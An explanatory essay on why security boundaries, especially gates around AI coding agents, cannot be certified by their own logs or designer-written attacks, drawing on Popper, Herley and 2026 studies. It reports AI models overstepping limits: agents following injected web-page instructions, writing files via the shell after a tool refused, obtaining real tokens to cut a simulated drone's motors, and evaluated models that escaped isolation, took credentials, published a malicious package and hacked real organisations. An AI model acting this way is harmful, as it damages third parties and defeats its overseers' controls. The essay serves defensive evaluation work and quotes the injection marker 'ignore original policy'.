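# Testing a security boundary without relying on its own evidence

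## What a security boundary claims and what would refute it

A security boundary is a mechanism meant to prevent a stated class of actions or information flows, whatever an attacker does within stated limits. File permissions on a shared computer, for example, should stop one user from reading another's mail. A web browser's boundary around each page should stop the page from reading files on the visitor's disk. The definition includes limits because no mechanism stops every attacker. A locked screen keeps out a passing colleague but does little against a thief with tools and time to take the computer apart. Security engineers write these limits down as a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have.

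The usual way to find out whether a boundary holds is to attack it. Boundaries that have stood for years do fall: at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024 one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, points out that decades of defensive research and a first-rate in-house attack team at Google had not prevented this. Anyone who wants to know what a clean test result is worth has to know first what the makers of the boundary claimed, and what would have counted against the claim. (Where the makers also wrote the attacks and kept the score, the result may be circular as well.)

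### A coding agent behind a gate

Much of the recent work on such tests concerns AI agents. An agent pairs a large language model, a program that generates text, with tools that act on the world. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do next and makes a tool call, whose result becomes its next observation. A coding agent's tools edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages.

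A model receives all its input as text, including both the developer's request and any web page it fetches. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instructions where the model will read them, and the agent carries them out. Siu and colleagues define the indirect form as one in which the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In the direct form, an authorised user types an instruction that conflicts with higher-ranking ones, such as the operator's system prompt.

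Developers often respond with a warning in the prompt. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls this annotation and distinguishes it from enforcement. A warning leaves the hostile text in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it, whereas enforcement removes the text before the model reads it or blocks the forbidden action afterwards. Operating systems leave enforcement to a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. Anderson's classic criteria for a reference monitor are that nobody can bypass it or tamper with it, and that its designers can verify that it works.

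*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies those three criteria to the protections in current coding agents. Rules written in the prompt met none of them. Checks in program code could also fail. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that the access checks were in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell.

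In the example used from here on, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project in the directory /work. The agent may write only under /work and may send data only to listed hosts, such as the company's code server and a public package registry. The model proposes commands, and a separate program, the gate, checks each one before it runs and either passes or blocks it. The developer is honest, but an attacker has written a web page that the agent will read while looking up an error message. The gate is the security boundary, and it sits where a reference monitor should be. It is unclear whether the gate also meets Anderson's criteria, because it checks only the command, and a harmless-looking command may start a program that starts another.

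### The claim as a universal statement

Let T be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and F the set of forbidden effects. The boundary claim is then:

*For every attack a in T, running a produces no effect in F.*

In the example, T contains every page the attacker could write, and F contains two kinds of effect: a change to a file outside /work and a transfer of data to an unlisted host. A breach is a forbidden effect that actually occurs.

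The claim is false if any attack in T produces an effect in F when run, so a single breach refutes it. Failed attacks can't prove it unless they cover all of T and the system behaves the same way every time. Agents that read the open web are far from meeting either condition. If a tester tries 1,000 different pages and the gate holds each time, the tester has learned something about 1,000 members of T. There are about 10 to the power 198 possible pages of just one hundred printable characters, and an attacker can write longer ones. Even the results for pages already tried are somewhat uncertain, because a language model usually picks its words with a degree of chance, so a page that fails today may work tomorrow.

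Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack runs that end in a breach. Three breaches in 1,000 runs make a rate of 0.3 percent. That rate is useful for choosing between two gates, but it refutes the boundary claim just as a rate of 60 percent would. Even a low rate matters in practice, because an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts at 0.3 percent should expect about three successes.

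Some designers make a weaker claim. Alpay and Alpay's formal definition allows hostile text to change the probability of a violation by at most a tolerance ε, compared with harmless text that carries the same permitted information. A single breach does not refute this kind of claim, so a tester has to estimate probabilities. The designer must therefore decide before testing which of the two claims to test. Alpay and Alpay state that the violations they measure establish insecurity in the setting they tested, but that an absence of violations would not certify security in general.

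Karl Popper built the theory of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* on the same asymmetry between refutation and confirmation. Experience can never verify a universal statement, since the next case may contradict it, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. A theory that passes a test has therefore passed only "for the time being", and later results may still overthrow it. Popper required that a scientific theory be refutable by experience.

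On Popper's account, scientific laws are prohibitions, and boundary claims have much the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". The gate's designer likewise claims that there is no page that gets a file written outside /work. Popper's term for a statement that can contradict a law is a basic statement. It reports that a particular thing exists at a particular place and time, and other people must be able to check it. "At 14:02 a command from the agent changed a file in the developer's home directory" has this form.

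A single breach refutes the boundary claim, but a report of a breach does so only if it is true, so the report needs checking. An apparent counter-instance can be a faulty measurement. For example, a backup program may have touched that file at 14:02. Popper allowed that scientists are often right not to drop a theory at the first conflicting report.

### Herley's argument

If boundary claims are so easy to refute in principle, it may seem odd that security has a reputation for claims nobody can test. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, located the trouble in a different sort of claim. The argument of Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, goes in five steps:

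1. To call a system secure is to claim that bad outcomes will not happen to it, and the claim reaches into the future without an end date.
2. If someone predicts an event and sets no deadline, the event can prove the prediction right, but no amount of waiting can prove it wrong. "This six-character password will be guessed" survives any number of quiet years. (Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.)
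3. An observer can therefore find out that a system is insecure, by seeing a bad outcome, and can never find out that it is secure.
4. "Measure X is necessary for security" means that every secure system has X. Only a secure system without X could refute it.
5. Since nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can ever produce that counterexample. No possible observation refutes the claim that X is necessary.

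The claim "this system is insecure", without a specified date or attacker, has the same logical form as "unicorns exist". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the unicorn claim as an example of a statement that no failed search can show to be false. There might always be a unicorn somewhere no one has looked.

Herley also rejects two obvious ways around this problem. The first is to prove that X is necessary instead of observing it. But a proof needs assumptions about the attacker, and while a successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption that the attacker *cannot* do something, no event will ever expose a mistaken assumption that the attacker *can*. The second is to define security so that it includes X, which makes the claim true but empty. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) gives an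 example: someone who tries to show by pure deduction that a password makes a system more secure ends up saying that passwords block those attackers for whom a password is a barrier.

Weakening the claim to "X improves security" does not help much either. If users with the measure and users without it fare equally well, its defenders can reply that the measure is a backup and the main defence never failed, that attackers found an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the sample. Any of these replies may be correct, but defenders can always give one of them, so the equal outcomes do not refute the claim.

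Herley argues that, as a result, new information can justify adding a countermeasure but never removing one, so advice piles up until nobody could follow it. For example, using a different password for every account is a sensible way to stop one stolen password from opening the others. But a user with a hundred random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, including which password belongs to which account. That is about as much as the first 1,362 decimal places of π.

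Security can still be tested under Herley's argument, which concerns claims of *necessity*. He stresses that claims of *sufficiency* remain open to refutation, because a successful attack on a system that has X shows that X was not enough. The boundary claim is a claim of sufficiency, since it says that the gate is enough to prevent these effects under the given threat model. Herley's objection does apply to the claim that "no agent is safe without a gate", which is a claim of necessity.

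Herley suggests a partial way to make necessity claims testable. The person who recommends a measure states the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. If the conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim was false. For the gate, the claim might be that if each of these 100 hostile pages is run once without it, at least one will cause a write outside /work. Someone can test this by switching the gate off on a spare machine and running the pages. This claim is much narrower than the original, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for being able to test it. Herley warns against conditions too vague to check, such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough.

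### From "the sandbox is secure" to a refutable claim

According to Herley and van Oorschot, showing that X happens under assumptions A, B and C is enough to refute a theory of the form "X should never happen under assumptions A, B and C". "The sandbox is secure" (a sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts what a program can access) does not have that form. It leaves out what should never happen and which attackers the sandbox should stop, so its defender can answer every successful attack by saying the sandbox wasn't meant to prevent it.

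For the coding agent the missing parts might read as follows:

- *What the attacker wants:* a changed file outside /work, or data at a host that is not on the list.
- *What the attacker knows:* the two rules, the list of hosts and the source code of the gate.
- *What the attacker controls:* the full text of one web page that the agent reads. The gate, the list, the model, the developer's request and the equipment that records the result are out of reach.
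- *What the attacker can spend:* 1,000 runs, each with a page of the attacker's choosing and each at most an hour long.

The claim then becomes: *whatever pages such an attacker writes, in none of the 1,000 runs does a command from the agent, or any program that such a command starts, change a file outside /work or send data to an unlisted host.* The hour and the run count replace Herley's endless future. Because the claim includes programs that a command starts, the designer can't excuse a breach by saying that the gate approved only the first command. The claim is about effects on files and network traffic, so a blocked command does not count in its favour if the file changed anyway.

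A precise claim covers only what somebody thought to write down. Suppose the hostile page gets the agent to upload the company's source code to the public package registry. The code has leaked, but the boundary claim still holds because the registry is on the list. Böhme makes the general point that turning a broad property such as confidentiality into a checkable definition gives attackers the chance to violate the property while satisfying the definition. Sometimes nobody has thought of the property at all. For example, Google shipped an image-cropping tool with Android 9 in 2018, but researchers didn't report until 2023 that the cropped-away part of the picture was still in the file.

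An attack may also fall outside the threat model. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines took 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Murray and colleagues gave the first proof of information-flow security for a kernel of its class. Spectre, an attack that appeared some years later, uses small differences in processor timing to infer secrets, and the proof's model did not cover timing. Before Spectre, it was easy to confuse the theorem with the everyday claim that seL4 keeps secrets confidential. The theorem still holds for its model, but the everyday claim turned out to be false on processors vulnerable to the attack.

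A designer can abuse this distinction by claiming after each breach that no realistic attacker would have done such a thing. This is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which Herley and van Oorschot use as an example. The remedy is to settle the threat model and the list of forbidden effects before the first attack runs. A breach from inside the threat model then refutes the claim. If harm comes from outside the model, the claim still holds within its narrow scope, but the designer needs to make a new one. Böhme recommends routinely looking for evidence against the system's security, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking again. For the gate, the first revision would probably concern the package registry.

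## How a system becomes the witness to its own security

Suppose the gate's designer revises the claim to cover the package registry and then tests the new version. The designer writes 200 hostile pages, has the agent read each one and checks the gate's log, which lists 200 blocked commands and no breaches. The result is weaker than it looks because all the evidence comes from the gate and its designer. The designer chose the attacks with the same dangers in mind as when writing the gate's rules, and the gate produced the log.

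Self-witness circularity is the fault of supporting a claim about a security boundary with evidence that the boundary, or the assumptions behind it, produced. The reasoning is circular because nobody can rely on the evidence without already trusting the boundary or its designer's assumptions about the attacker. The term is not established, and the fault goes by several names. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a closely related fault "self-attestation". Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, write of "self-evaluation bias" in agents that grade their own work. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) uses "circularity" for the risk of building a security metric from attacks that have already succeeded.

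Designers come to rely on a system's own evidence of its security in four ways, and a single test may combine them. They write the attacks themselves, count the gate's decisions as the result, keep the record where the attacker can alter it, or build the test and the gate from the same list.

### When the designers write the attacks

The gate's designer knows that a shell command can copy a file, move it or redirect output into it, so the gate has a rule for each. The same designer then writes hostile test pages to make the agent copy, move or redirect. If the designer never considered that a project's build script can also write files, the gate has no rule for build scripts and no test page uses one.

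Bhardwaj and colleagues met this problem with programs that check whether an AI agent has finished its task. The natural way to test such a checker is to feed it faulty work and count how much it accepts. But if the checker's author invents the faults, they come from the failures the author already had in mind and wrote the checker to catch. The score then measures only the author's consistency. This is useful, since people do forget their own rules, but it doesn't show whether the checker catches failures the author never thought of.

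Author-written attacks also tend to resemble one another. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a filter they had built for text that AI applications exchange with their tools. Almost two thirds of the 5,000 texts in their test corpus were other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers were malicious, and each of those contained its own attack marker, such as "ignore original policy". A rule that checked only for those four wrappers classified 81.1 percent of the corpus correctly, compared with 71.1 percent for the filter's stand-alone rule engine, which had 93 patterns.

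In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a server they built that lets a language model fly a drone. They treat the model as untrusted, and the server enforces limits on altitude, speed and area. When the model sends a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server first returns a warning and a one-time token, and the model must resend the command with the token. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 adversarial cases in nine classes, stated the required outcome of each in advance and ran them against the live server with a simulated autopilot. Most cases called for a refusal, but four required the server to let a command through, because a server that blocked everything would pass a suite made only of refusals.

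All 29 cases came out as specified, but Ramos Silva and Burke say this is not a security assurance. They wrote the cases themselves and ran them on their own server, with no physical aircraft and no adversary unfamiliar with the design. Six of the 29 were regression tests, which check that a fault from an earlier review has not come back. They write that the score means "the guard behaved as specified on every case we could think to pose". They also list what would change their verdict: a test suite by someone who did not build the server, an outside penetration test, and injection attacks written against the published tool descriptions rather than their own threat model.

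Their live trials justified the caution. The suite's token cases covered forged, expired, replayed and mismatched tokens. When the authors gave real models a mission with injected instructions, every forged authorisation code failed, as in the suite. But some models then requested a genuine token, returned it as the procedure required and cut the simulated drone's motors. Only the limits on altitude, speed and area held unconditionally. The confirmation step had worked as designed, but the weakness was in the design, so more cases derived from that design would probably have passed too.

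### When the gate's decisions count as the result

A hostile page could get the agent to run the project's own test program, and that program could change a file in the developer's home directory. If the gate classifies the command as harmless, it logs the command as "passed", and a report compiled from the log shows no breach. Breaches usually happen because the gate misclassifies a command, so the log is least reliable when there has been a breach.

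Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that allows a command, denies it or refers it to a person. In one pass, Jing ran 65 test programs without enforcing the gate's decisions and compared snapshots of a directory tree from before and after each run. Twenty-five programs produced an effect that the gate should have prevented. Jing knew this only from the changes on disk, and remarks that a report which counts decisions cannot show an escape.

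An agent keeps acting after a command is blocked, so the block does not determine the outcome either. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed agents after a guardrail blocked one of their actions. In 12 of 13 runs where the guardrail blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to complete the authorised one, as a designer would want. In all nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the agent did not complete that action. A tally of decisions would show 22 identical blocks, and would not show whether an agent later reached the forbidden effect by another path.

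Even the detection rate depends on how the designers choose to count. The filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited can allow a text, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. In the same run, it detected 94.77 percent of the malicious texts if referrals count as detections, and 0.80 percent if only blocks do. To reach the higher figure, it sent 68.5 percent of all traffic to a reviewer. Neither figure is the right one for the boundary claim, which depends on whether anything forbidden happened after the reviewer decided.

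Stronger attacks may not expose a fault in the scoring. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on the text in an internal slot that the guardrail could read during the evaluation. The attack, the prompts and the judge were the same each time.

### When the attacker can alter the record

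Suppose the gate keeps its log in a file under /work. The agent is allowed to write anywhere under /work, so a hostile page can have it delete lines from the log, and the claim as worded does not forbid this. The designer planned to use the log to show that no attack had succeeded, but the log can be trusted only if no attack reached it. Keeping the log there also contradicts the gate's threat model, which assumes that the attacker cannot reach the recording equipment.

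In Jing's experiment, the ledger of results was in a directory that the test programs could write to, and two of the 65 programs targeted it. One tried to empty the ledger and the other tried to add a forged row, and both succeeded in a pass without the gate. The software that ran the tests found no ledger, started a new one and continued, so Jing lost the 47 rows already written in that pass. The disk snapshots did not cover that directory, so the surviving record listed the program that had emptied the ledger as having done nothing.

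A common protection is to chain the entries. Each new entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that anyone who changes an old entry breaks the match with the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out two gaps in this scheme:

- The last entry has no successor to hold its fingerprint. It is also the entry that contains the final verdict, and so the one an attacker would most like to change.
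- The computation involves no secret. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every fingerprint and leave a chain that checks out perfectly.

For the same reason, *Traceable World State* (2026), a paper on logs for robots, describes its chained log as tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Detecting a complete replacement of the log requires a digital signature or a copy of the final fingerprint kept out of the attacker's reach. *CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on evidence from compromised networks, makes this a design rule: privileged access to the monitored environment should not give control over the evidence. An agent's transcript needs the same protection as a log.

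### When the test and the gate share a list

The designer of the gate may keep one file meant to list every command that can write to disk. The gate uses the file to decide which commands to inspect, and a small test program uses it to generate one hostile page for each command. If a command is missing from the file, the gate doesn't inspect it and the test doesn't try it, so the pass rate can be 100 percent even when the file is incomplete. Handing the test to an outsider doesn't fix this if the outsider starts from the same file.

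Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same mistake inside a single checker, which was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It read a reference file of law reporters (the published series in which court decisions appear), built a search pattern from their abbreviations, searched the document with that pattern and looked up every citation it found. An invented case in a reporter missing from the file did not match the pattern. The checker therefore found no citations, concluded that no citation was invalid and passed the document. Since invented citations are more likely than real ones to name an unlisted reporter, the checker was weakest where its users most needed it. (A check that passes because the thing it should examine is absent is a vacuous check.)

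Jing nearly reported a result of this kind. The gate has a rule that compares the files a user declares in advance with the files a command touches. For the test, Jing's software filled in the declarations by extracting file names from the commands. Every declaration therefore matched its command, so the rule could never fire, and the test round with declarations measured the same thing as the round without them.

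Shared material can also inflate a score without fully determining it. The filter of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compares incoming text with a reference set of 561 distinct examples. Of these, 412 appeared word for word in the corpus used to test the filter. When the authors removed the shared records, the overall detection rate barely changed, from 94.77 to 94.94 percent. But most of those records were texts without a wrapper, which are the hardest for the filter, so removing them also made the test easier. Among malicious texts without a wrapper, the filter detected 92.41 percent of the 303 that were also in the reference set and 83.18 percent of the 642 that were not. This comparison is observational, so the shared texts may have been easier for some other reason, but a nine-point gap is enough to disqualify the corpus as a neutral test.

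### Self-attestation

Bhardwaj and colleagues formally define part of this fault. Let *s* be the subject of a check, *f* the procedure that extracts some property of *s*, and *Q* the criterion the extracted value must meet. The check computes Q(f(s)). Under Definition 9.1, the check is self-attested if *s* controls f(s), which means that *s* can set the extracted value whether or not it has the property.

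In the running example, suppose the gate gets a list from each program of the files it has changed, and checks that they are all under /work. The program is *s*, the list is f(s), and *Q* is the condition that every file on the list is under /work. The program writes its own list, so the check is self-attested.

Proposition 9.1 states that for every self-attested check there is a subject that passes the check although the property fails. The proof is short:

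1. Take a subject *s\** that violates the property, such as a program that changes a file in the developer's home directory.
2. At least one value satisfies *Q*, because otherwise the check would never pass anything. A list containing only /work/notes.txt is such a value.
3. The subject controls f(s\*), so it can return this value whatever it has done.
4. The check computes Q(f(s\*)), finds the criterion satisfied and passes *s\**.

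The proof assumes that some subject can violate the property, which is reasonable because otherwise nobody would need the check. It shows that passing the check does not rule out that a program misreports its files, not that any particular program does so.

Bhardwaj and colleagues agree that the proof is immediate, since a subject that supplies the evidence for a test can pass it by lying. They say the difficulty lies in noticing that a check has this form. In program code, a line that reads a value from a trusted source looks the same as a line that reads it from the subject. They found three checks of this form in their own software, in parts that shared no code, and they say that whoever wrote each one could have proved the proposition on request.

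One check required every passing verdict to include an explanation. It tested whether the explanation was empty by calling a trimming function that belonged to the explanation object itself, so an object with no explanation could redefine the function to return "looks-fine". Another check tested an installer against a fake Python interpreter that always reported success, although real interpreters on many systems refuse that kind of installation. When this test was rewritten, five of the seven new cases failed on the old installer, while the original assertion still passed. In the third example, the record of which checker had decided a run came from the checker itself.

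Two commercial AI agents found these faults while auditing code they had not written, and the authors reproduced each finding by hand. The authors have no estimate of how many similar faults the agents missed, so the cases establish that self-attestation occurs in careful work, but not how often. Their remedy is "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". For the gate, this means reading the disk to find out which files changed.

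Self-attestation covers tests that use the gate's decisions or an alterable log as evidence, because the party under test can influence the value. It does not cover the problem of designers writing the attacks themselves. An accurate snapshot of the disk may confirm that none of the designer's 200 pages caused a forbidden write, without anyone supplying a false value, but the test is still limited by the assumptions the designer used to choose those pages.

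### Whether the argument holds

The case against self-testing can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A clean result supports the boundary claim only to the extent that a breachable gate would probably have produced a different result.
2. When the evidence comes from the gate or from its designer's assumptions, a breachable gate would have produced the same clean result.
3. A clean result of this kind therefore gives the boundary claim no support.

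Simple arithmetic makes the first premise plausible. Suppose that half of all gates of this type are breachable, and that sound gates always give a clean result. If 95 percent of breachable gates also give one, a clean result lowers the probability that this gate is breachable from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If only 20 percent of breachable gates do, the probability falls to about 17 percent. If all of them do, it stays at 50 percent.

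The second premise is too strong, because designers do sometimes find flaws in their own systems. Jing converted 216 test cases from an earlier Windows study to Linux and predicted that the gate would wrongly allow none of them. It allowed 30 that the earlier study had marked for refusal. Many of these were conversion errors, but ten reflected real differences between the platforms and could be blind spots in the gate. Ramos Silva and Burke likewise ran the live trials in which attacks got past their own confirmation step. In both examples, the designers could get an unwelcome result because the attacks came from outside the current design, either from an older set of cases or from language models acting on their own.

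Experiments by Park and Choi suggest that what a judge can observe matters more than how good the judge is. They let an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work and measured the effect of each revision with a simulated population of users that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them the measured change was zero or negative. A strong model then judged the revisions using the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44 percent of the cycles it accepted had made the work worse. On another task, where success could be verified from the work itself, the same judge accepted no false progress. This was a pilot study with few runs. If the finding carries over to security boundaries, a designer who inspects the disk directly can judge a write outside /work as well as an outsider can, but an impartial outsider who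 has only the gate's log cannot judge it.

Teams can also remove some of the circularity by deciding what to count before they know the outcome. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* measures how few steps separate untrusted content from a sensitive action in an agent's log. It computes this distance for all 454 eligible pairs of content and action, whether or not the attack worked. Tracing only the paths of successful attacks would have built the answer into the measure.

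A clean self-test therefore supports a narrower conclusion: the boundary resists the attacks that the designers tried, if they measured the effects independently of the gate. The test gives no support against attacks that the shared assumptions exclude, and none at all if the evidence would have looked clean whatever happened.

### What self-testing can support

Designers have good reasons to attack their own systems, the most obvious being access. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had the code, the corpus and a record of every decision, and they used them to correct their own earlier claims. In one configuration of their filter, the threshold meant to block malicious texts had done so only among the first 48 of 5,000 requests. All the later blocks came from a component that was meant to inspect the system's output but had been running on a copy of the input. They also found that the first version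 of their paper had presented the results of the rule engine alone as those of the complete system. An outsider with only the published description would have had little chance of finding any of this.

Designers also know where they took shortcuts. The person who decided that the gate should inspect only the first command in a chain is well placed to write a page that exploits the unchecked second command. An outsider may need weeks to find the same hole, and the developer would rather close it before then.

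Regression tests are valuable because old faults return. Jing found that when the gate's software failed to parse a malformed command, it passed on an empty list of targets, so the gate denied nothing. After the repair, the gate refuses any command it cannot parse. A test that repeats the malformed command after every code change will fail if someone accidentally undoes the repair. The designer wrote both the repair and the test, but this does no harm because the test is only used to show that one known fault has not returned.

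Checking whether the gate conforms to its specification is useful for similar reasons. If the specification says that the gate blocks writes outside /work, an ordinary copy command that gets through is enough to show a failure, without hiring an attacker. The tests should include permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, as the drone suite did, since a gate that blocks everything is useless to the developer. Such a suite is also cheap enough to run after every change, unlike testing by outside attackers.

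A true report of a breach refutes the claim that the boundary holds, even if the system's designer did the testing. The designer has no obvious motive to invent a breach, and others can repeat the test. A clean result has neither advantage. The textbook *Security Engineering* observes that evaluation is both necessary and hard because often one party pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. Here the developer who runs the agent bears that risk, and so has reason to want more than the designer's word.

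After testing the 200 pages, the designer can claim that the gate follows its specification on the cases in the suite, that the faults covered by regression tests have not returned, and that one version of the gate does better than another on the same pages. The designer can also report observed effects if they were measured independently of the gate: *on these 200 pages, which we wrote ourselves, a snapshot kept on a separate machine showed no change outside /work, and a separate network monitor recorded no transfer to an unlisted host.* To extend the claim to "whatever pages such an attacker writes", the designer needs attacks that did not come from their own list.

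## What makes a tester independent

The gate's designer could have an outside firm write its own hostile pages, run them and report how many got through. Whether this makes the test independent depends on what the firm and the designer still have in common. For example, both may use the same language model to think up attacks, even if they have different owners.

### Five kinds of independence

A tester can be independent in organisation and pay, in authorship, in code, in information and in errors. A tester may have any of these kinds of independence without the others, and each addresses different ways a test can become circular.

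A tester is independent in organisation and pay if they work for someone other than the gate's designer and lose nothing if the gate fails. This weakens the motive to count results in whichever way makes the gate look best. It doesn't by itself keep the gate's own evidence out of the test, because an outside firm can still run the designer's own pages and copy its verdict from the gate's log. The independence is also partial, since the designer usually picks and pays the firm.

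Authorship is independent when someone other than the designer writes the attacks. This helps to the extent that the new author thinks of attacks the designer wouldn't, but it doesn't affect how anyone scores the results.

A tester's code is independent when the program that decides whether a breach occurred shares no files and no machine with the gate. The gate's decisions then no longer count as the result, the agent can't alter the record, and a command missing from the gate's list is not automatically missing from the test. A designer can arrange this without hiring anyone. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that help to build and release a commercial design product. When an agent asks a server to install a new version, a reply of "accepted" proves only that the request arrived, so the procedure also requires checking which version is running.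 The paper calls this source-independent verification and notes that it need not involve another person, organisation or model.

A tester can be independent in information, meaning that they haven't seen the designer's notes on which attacks to fear. This matters when the list of attacks they share is in their heads rather than in a file. But the gate's threat model assumes the attacker has its source code, so a tester who isn't allowed to read the code is weaker than the attacker in the claim. It is sensible to give the tester the claim and the code, but withhold the designer's test pages until the tester has written some attacks.

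A tester's errors are independent when it overlooks different things from the designer. Independent authorship and information matter mostly because they help achieve this, and no contract can guarantee that the errors will differ. Suppose the designer and the tester each overlook 10 percent of the ways through the gate. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss 1 percent of the ways through. If the tester misses half of what the designer missed, both miss 5 percent.

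### Separate authors and shared errors

The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make programs dependable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are unrelated, two of them should fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

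John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

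The versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Unrelated failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Versions from one university also failed together with versions from the other, so having programmers on opposite sides of a continent did not make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in those parts, even if the mistakes themselves are quite different.

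The experiment covered only one problem, and every student read the same specification. A second author may still be worth the money, because most of the failing inputs caused only one version to fail. But the experiment does rule out multiplying the miss rates as if they were unrelated. It is hard to write gate rules for a program that starts another program, and an outside tester may overlook such a program for the same reason.

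Language models now write both defences and tests, and different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it.

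The models in both studies are more than a year old, and neither study measured how often an attack-writing model misses what a gate-writing model missed. Pang and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that a reviewing agent with the builder's premises and context may simply restate the builder's conclusion, but they don't measure it. Using another company's model to write the attacks is still cheap and probably worth doing, but it doesn't justify the 1 percent figure.

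### The Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that a boundary around their own tests had failed. Irregular, a firm with offices in Israel and the US, tests models for them before release. Many of its exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The companies turn off some safeguards for these runs to measure what a model can do, so safety depends heavily on isolating the model. In the runs where the boundary failed, the model was supposed to have no internet access.

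According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), models in six runs got into the systems of three real organisations. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

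On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a model that had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, and the model was Muse Spark 1.1. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation".

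The evidence for isolation was weak. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, based on an understanding with Irregular that turned out to be mistaken. A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI describes its evaluation as intended to be isolated, which describes only the plan. In its statement, Meta attributes the error to Irregular and does not explain why Meta had believed the environment was isolated. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional. The firm had checked the fictional company name against real ones but missed the match.

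Anthropic and Irregular had separate staff and owners, and Irregular had built the environment. This did not help, because both companies believed the environment was isolated and neither had checked. Irregular also tested for at least three competing AI companies. Three uneventful evaluations would not have been three independent signs of good isolation, because they would all have relied on the same assumption.

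On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This unrelated event prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

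Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find an event this rare. The six runs made up about 0.004 percent of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. A reviewer who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. A single attempt to contact an outside computer from the test machine before the first run could have revealed the open connection directly. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

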